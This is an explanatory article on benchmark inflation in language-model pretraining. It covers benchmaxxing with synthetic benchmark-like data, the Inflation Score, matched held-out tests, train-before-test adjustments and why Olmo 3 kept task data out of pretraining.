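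Thankaraj, Abbas and colleagues use "benchmaxxing" to mean training on synthetic data that resembles a benchmark but contains none of its items, and they studied models trained this way in *Synthetic Data and the Rise of Spiky Intelligence*. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses the word more broadly, for any optimisation toward a benchmark that doesn't use its test set. That definition would cover a tuned mixture but not contamination. Developers usually guard against contamination by searching for copies and near-copies of test items, and benchmark-like synthetic data can pass that search.

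Thankaraj and colleagues' measure, the Inflation Score, needs two models and two tests. One model trains with the extra data and the other without it. Both then take the benchmark and a held-out set matched to it in the capability it requires. Let $B$ and $H$ be the first model's accuracy on the benchmark and on the held-out set, and let $B_0$ and $H_0$ be the second model's. The score is the growth in the gap between the tests:

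$$\text{Inflation Score} = (B - H) - (B_0 - H_0) = (B - B_0) - (H - H_0).$$

The right-hand side rearranges the same terms into the gain on the benchmark minus the gain on the held-out set, which is easier to interpret. Here is an example with invented accuracies, in per cent.

| Model | Benchmark | Held-out set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without synthetic data | 40 | 36 | 4 |
| With synthetic data | 62 | 43 | 19 |
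| Gain | 22 | 7 | 15 |

The Inflation Score is 15 points. A developer who looked only at the benchmark would see a gain of 22 points, of which 7 carried over to the held-out set. Subtracting the first gap matters because the held-out set was already 4 points harder for a model without special preparation.

In the earlier model of a gain, $\Delta_j = u + v_a + s_j$, both tests share the general part $u$ and the ability-specific part $v_a$. These cancel, leaving the difference between the test-specific parts, so the Inflation Score measures only benchmark-specific gain. A model that improved at mathematics but became much worse at common-sense reasoning could still have a score of zero.

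Thankaraj and colleagues compared training on synthetic, benchmark-like data with training directly on the test set, at several model sizes, and found that the synthetic data can inflate benchmark scores just as much. So even if a developer proves that no test item entered the training data, the score may still be inflated.

### Choosing the held-out set

The Inflation Score is reliable only if the two tests are well matched, because a difference in difficulty can produce a positive score when there is no inflation. Suppose extra training multiplies a model's odds of solving any problem by 2.33. Its accuracy would rise from 50% to 70% on the benchmark, but from 10% to about 21% on a harder held-out set. The Inflation Score would be 9 points, even though the odds improved by the same factor on every problem.

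A held-out set can also be too similar to the benchmark. *Benchmark Inflation* (Haimes, Wenner and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for building a held-out set after a benchmark's release, and notes how hard it is to make one similar enough to the original. A close imitation works well for finding memorised answers, but less well for finding benchmaxxing, because a narrow gain can spread to new items of the same kind. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that training on duplicates of some benchmark items also raises scores on other items from the same benchmark. If the held-out set consisted of such items, the gain would raise both scores and cancel when one was subtracted from the other.

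For tuned mixtures, noise is a bigger obstacle than either of these. With 1,000 questions in each test and accuracies near 50%, each of the four accuracies has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If the errors are independent, the Inflation Score has a standard error of about 3.2 points. Testing both models on the same questions should reduce this somewhat, but retraining with a new seed adds variation. An inflation of 15 points would stand out clearly, but a mixture that gains 2 points on its targets can't produce an Inflation Score large enough to distinguish from noise unless its held-out scores fall. Reducing the score's standard error to half a point would take about 40,000 questions per test.

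### Rewriting the problems

Thankaraj and colleagues built Factory-GSM to test whether the inflated scores reflected any transferable skill. It rewrites GSM8K word problems, changing the surface context but keeping the structure of the solution. For example, a problem about a baker who makes 48 muffins, sells a quarter of them and bakes 10 more might become one about a workshop that makes 48 brackets, scraps a quarter of them and makes 10 more. In both, the number left is 48 − 12 + 10 = 46, and a model that works through the steps should do about equally well on either version.

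The benchmaxxed models did substantially worse on Factory-GSM. Thankaraj and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely on benchmark-specific shortcuts instead of robust reasoning. This is the natural interpretation if the rewritten problems are as clear as the originals.

An earlier rewrite of GSM8K shows why this condition matters. GSM-Symbolic altered the problems, partly by adding irrelevant details, and reported very large drops in accuracy as evidence that models match patterns instead of reasoning. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a rerun from March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the drop only when it included problems in which the added detail might reasonably affect the answer. Without them, the drop was far smaller. The models had partly been guessing sensibly what the question meant. Factory-GSM changes the setting, which seems less likely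 to create ambiguity, but the same precaution applies. The fairest measure is how much more accuracy the benchmaxxed model loses than an otherwise identical model trained without the synthetic data.

A model that had learned GSM8K's common sequences of steps as templates could also still do well on Factory-GSM, because the rewriting preserves those sequences. *GSM-SEM* (2026) goes further by changing the facts of a problem as well as its wording. It also generates new variants on demand, so there is no fixed set of rewritten problems for a later model to memorise.

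Thankaraj and colleagues then audited 46 open-weight models and found similar patterns. Evidence from released models is weaker than evidence from the controlled runs because developers rarely release a version of each model trained without the suspect data. Without that comparison, a gap between two tests could reflect a difference in difficulty or a general strength in one style of problem.

### From synthetic data to ordinary text

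Synthetic data made for benchmaxxing can imitate a benchmark's format, length, vocabulary and typical solution in every example, while a mixture search can only raise the share of a large group of ordinary documents, most of which look nothing like a test. Even BETR, which selects individual documents for their similarity to benchmark examples, found pages that were only moderately similar. The synthetic results show how large a benchmark-specific gain can get without contamination, but not that a search over web topics produces one that large. The held-out gains of tuned mixtures suggest that it usually doesn't.

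They apply more directly when the data pool contains synthetic text, which is now common. Synthetic data and text about code make up a quarter of the Laguna XS.2 mixture, and CLIMB gave a large weight to a synthetic collection. If one domain consists of benchmark-like problems, it will lower the target's bits per byte more than any domain of ordinary text, and the search will raise its share up to the repetition cap. This can happen without the developer intending it, as long as they include the domain and target the benchmark.

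Thankaraj and colleagues also compared two ways of detecting the specialised data: searching for training texts whose vectors lie close to those of test items, and searching for training texts that push the model's parameters in the same direction as the test items do. The second method, called gradient similarity, worked better, though imperfectly.

DoGE and FastMix give more weight to a domain when its gradient aligns with the target's gradient. If the target is a benchmark, they therefore favour domains that show the same kind of signal that Thankaraj and colleagues use as a warning.

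### The same practice for every model

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably detect or prevent preparation for a test. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes adopted it. The equivalent for language models is to fine-tune every model on the same task data before comparing them. This adjusts for what they call "training on the test task", which includes choosing a pretraining mixture by its benchmark scores.

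They applied the idea to 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, divided into those trained before and after November 2023. From about that date, developers' reports began to mention instruction data in pretraining, web text rewritten as questions and answers, and mixtures chosen through benchmark trials. To compare the groups at equal compute, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted

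$$A = r + \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N,$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $r$ is the accuracy expected from guessing, $C$ is pretraining compute and $c_e$ is the point at which accuracy starts to rise above guessing. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' average advantage.

The practice data for MMLU, about 100,000 questions and 30 million tokens, came mostly from the training sets of other multiple-choice tests. The practice data for GSM8K contained about 600,000 mathematics problems and 200 million tokens. Each model trained on its practice set three times. The table shows the estimated advantage, in percentage points, before and after this practice.

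| Comparison | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer against older models | MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer against older models | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with early practice against the same models without it | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with early practice against the same models without it | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer against older models, choosing a letter | ARC-Challenge | 12.0 | 1.4 |
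| Newer against older models, choosing a letter | HellaSwag | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models had a large advantage before practice, but it was no longer statistically significant afterwards. The older models benefited most, often rising from chance level to more than ten points above it.

The middle rows show a check on the method. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained copies of some of the older models on the practice data for one pass, which gave the copies an artificial advantage about the same size as the real one. The advantage disappeared after both the copies and the originals were given further practice. The adjustment can therefore remove an advantage that is known to come from task training.

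The last two rows help to explain what the newer models had learned. With the usual cloze scoring, in which a model rates the text of each answer, newer models had no significant advantage on ARC-Challenge or HellaSwag. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. That lead disappeared after practice on MMLU-style questions, even though those questions weren't taken from HellaSwag. When models took MMLU in the cloze format, the newer models' advantage fell from 6.8 points to 0.8 without any practice. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions, but there is little sign that they knew more. Memorised test items can't easily explain this pattern, since memorisation should help in both formats.

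A change in the mixture could add as much practice on exam-style questions as the MMLU set provides. The set's 30 million tokens are 0.0005% of a run of 6 trillion. If a developer raises a domain's share of such a run from 2% to 8%, the model trains on 360 billion more tokens from that domain, and one in 12,000 of them would have to belong to exam-style questions to match the MMLU set. Concentrated practice at the end of training is probably much more effective than the same questions scattered through a long run. Still, a domain being almost entirely ordinary prose doesn't rule out this kind of gain.

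### Does this apply to tuned mixtures?

The comparison between older and newer models can't isolate the effect of tuned mixtures. The newer group includes Gemma and Llama 3, whose developers chose mixtures through benchmark trials, but it also includes models trained directly on instructions or rewritten questions. That training should have a much stronger effect, so the result would look the same even if tuned mixtures had contributed nothing.

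A tie at equal compute could also hide a real improvement in data. Developers of newer models tend to train small models on more tokens than is compute-optimal, because small models are cheaper to run. This should lower their scores at a given amount of compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that newer, smaller models still match older, larger ones, with Llama 3 8B close to Llama 2 70B. Better data may therefore have made up for the less efficient choice of size.

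The BETR experiments give a more direct hint. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that older models rise above guessing on MMLU at around $10^{22}$ training operations, and that 64,000 practice examples lower this threshold to about $6 \times 10^{20}$. The 7-billion-parameter BETR models trained on 140 billion tokens used about $6 \times 10^{21}$ operations. The one trained on unfiltered web text scored barely above guessing, as expected below the first threshold, while the one aimed at MMLU scored 53.0%. Selecting ordinary web pages had lowered the threshold, as explicit practice does. Giving both models equal practice could show whether those pages taught the model to answer by choosing a letter or taught it the subjects.

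Practice could also help developers compare mixtures. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, as the Olmix study usually does to check a mixture, takes about $6 \times 10^{20}$ operations. After practice, that model's MMLU accuracy would just be starting to be informative. The 30-million-parameter proxies used only about a thousandth of that compute, so bits per byte would remain the better measure for them.

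### Ranking models by their potential

In a follow-up study first posted in July 2025, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested whether equal practice makes benchmarks agree on how models rank. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each of 61 models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on the training examples of each of 24 benchmarks. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They then ranked the models on each test.

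They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs ranked in the same order on two benchmarks minus the share ranked in opposite orders. Averaged over all pairs of benchmarks, tau rose from 0.52 before practice to 0.76 after. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks put a random pair of models in the same order 76% of the time before practice and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs. For the two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, it rose from 0.55 to 0.84, which means that much of the earlier disagreement between tests of the same ability came from uneven preparation.

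A single underlying factor also accounted for more of the variation in scores after practice (86%) than before it (70%). This factor rises with pretraining compute. Zhang and colleagues interpret it as a model's potential, and suggest that the other factors in ordinary benchmark scores may partly reflect differences in models' exposure to the tasks during training.

The study doesn't show that mixtures hardly matter once every model has practised. Its models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and such differences in scale would produce a dominant common factor whatever the data. When two mixtures are compared at the same model size and training length, all of the difference between them could lie in the remaining 14%, or in a part of the common factor too small to see across such a wide range of model sizes.

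Zhang and colleagues measured how well each base model, before any fine-tuning, predicted text written in 2025 from Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and arXiv. The resulting ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average tau of 0.78. In Wettig and colleagues' experiments, the model trained on the natural distribution predicted web text better than the model trained on the tuned topic and format mixture, but its benchmark average was 3.0 points lower. If text prediction also indicates how well models of the same size will do after fine-tuning, a developer who gave both models the same fine-tuning should see the tuned mixture's benchmark lead shrink or even reverse.

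### Worthless, or cheap to acquire?

If a tuned mixture's advantage disappears after both models get equal practice, there are two possible interpretations. The first is that the tuned model never had greater ability and had only seen more text in the style of the test, which practice then gave the comparison model too. The second is that the tuned model did have greater ability, but the comparison model could acquire the same ability from a little practice.

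Scores alone can't show whether one model was better at mathematics than another or only more familiar with the test's format. Two models might solve 40% and 20% of a set of mathematics problems, then both solve 60% after training on the same 600,000 worked problems. They may have started with equal mathematical ability but unequal familiarity with the format. Or the first may have been better at mathematics, and the training then taught both models the skills it already had and more. Two pianists might also play equally well after a year of coaching, but that wouldn't show that they were equally good before it.

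For MMLU, the evidence favours the first interpretation. Changing the format removed most of the newer models' advantage before they had any practice, and practice on one test's format removed it on other tests. An ability that depends on whether the answer is a letter is of little use to most people. GSM8K's practice set, however, contains problems with solutions, which presumably teach some arithmetic and planning as well as the expected style of answer. The disappearance of the 19-point gap on GSM8K is therefore much weaker evidence that the original advantage did not reflect greater ability.

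The same difficulty is clearer in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026), which replaces the practice set with reinforcement learning. A model first trains on one question with a known answer. It then trains on the benchmark's own questions without their answers, earning a reward whenever its answer matches the one it gives most often. On mathematics tests, fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter model initially outscored the base model by an average of 27 points, but this lead almost vanished after the training. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. However, many of the fine-tuned versions had already been trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Giving the base model a short course of the same kind shows that the gain was easy to obtain, but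 doesn't quite show that it was illusory.

The method doesn't erase every difference, though. The model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its much stronger R1 model kept a consistent lead. So a lead that remains after equal practice probably reflects something that brief training can't supply.

A weakness of this approach is that its results can depend on the choice of practice data. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples from different collections of worked solutions, its accuracy on MATH500, a subset of the MATH benchmark, varied by more than 16% depending on the collection. Two models tuned on different mixtures might also respond differently to the same collection. Results from Wang and Heckel's own method, which uses one labelled question, varied by less than 1% depending on the question chosen.

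Adding one percentage point of mathematics to a 6-trillion-token run takes 60 billion tokens that could have gone to something else. If 200 million tokens of practice would erase the resulting advantage, those 60 billion tokens were an inefficient way to get it. The advantage still benefits someone who uses the model as released, but not a developer who plans to fine-tune it for that task anyway. Zhang and colleagues recognise this, and recommend scores without practice for judging whether a model is ready to use and scores after practice for judging what it could become.

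Their design also does not measure a benefit that matters for general-purpose models. Each of their 24 rankings uses a different fine-tuned copy, which has to do well on only one test. A released model has to keep all its abilities at once and handle tasks that have no practice set. A mixture that made a model moderately good at all 24 tests could be more useful than its rival and still not lead in any of the 24 comparisons.

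### Using both checks on one mixture

The two methods detect different things, so a developer can learn more by using them together. The developer would train two models of the same size for the same length, one on the tuned mixture and one on the natural distribution. Both would be scored on the targets and on a matched held-out test, then given the same practice for the target and scored on it again. If the tuned model leads on its target before this practice, there are four possible results.

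| Does the lead appear on the matched test? | Does it survive equal practice? | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An ability that takes a lot of data to acquire |
| Yes | No | A real ability that a little practice can supply |
| No | No | Familiarity with the test's format or style |
| No | Yes | Content specific to the test, such as the facts behind its trivia questions or copies of its items |

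BETR's gain on TriviaQA might belong in the last row. Practice can teach a model to give short answers, but it can't teach who recorded a particular song unless the practice questions include that fact. A gain that remains after equal practice therefore doesn't prove a broad ability. Neither check detects specialisation, which requires tests of other abilities.

The extra training would take very little compute, since three passes through the 30-million-token MMLU set are less than a thousandth of a 100-billion-token run. Repeating the pretraining runs with several seeds would take far more, but it would be hard to do without when the leads are 1 or 2 points.

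### Why Olmo 3 kept task data out of pretraining

Giving every model the same ample practice removes the effect of uneven preparation. The Olmo 3 team (Ettinger and colleagues) took the opposite approach and did not deliberately include any practice in the main pretraining stage. They reserved question-and-answer pairs, chat examples and similar "task" data for midtraining and for the later stage that lets the model handle longer texts.

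Task data has an outsized effect on benchmark scores, and there is often too little of it, even with synthetic generation, to matter in a run of trillions of tokens. The effect on scores can mislead a developer comparing other sources. Suppose one collection of web pages would raise a score by 1 point more than another because its articles are better. If the second collection happens to include quiz pages worth 5 points, the developer will choose it and lose the better articles. The developer could have added the quiz pages later, using a fraction of the tokens.

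Both approaches address the problem that sources differ in how much practice they provide. Leaving task data out is simpler when comparing dozens of sources, because it requires no extra training. It works less well for tests like MMLU in its letter format, where a small model without practice can only guess. Ettinger and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using bits per byte in their small experiments.

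Their rule also applies only to data that someone has labelled as task data. Ordinary web pages include homework help, quizzes and exam guides, and the search over web topics could favour topics with more of these. Pretraining on Olmo 3's mixture still counts as training on the test task under Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' definition, because that search minimised error on the benchmarks.
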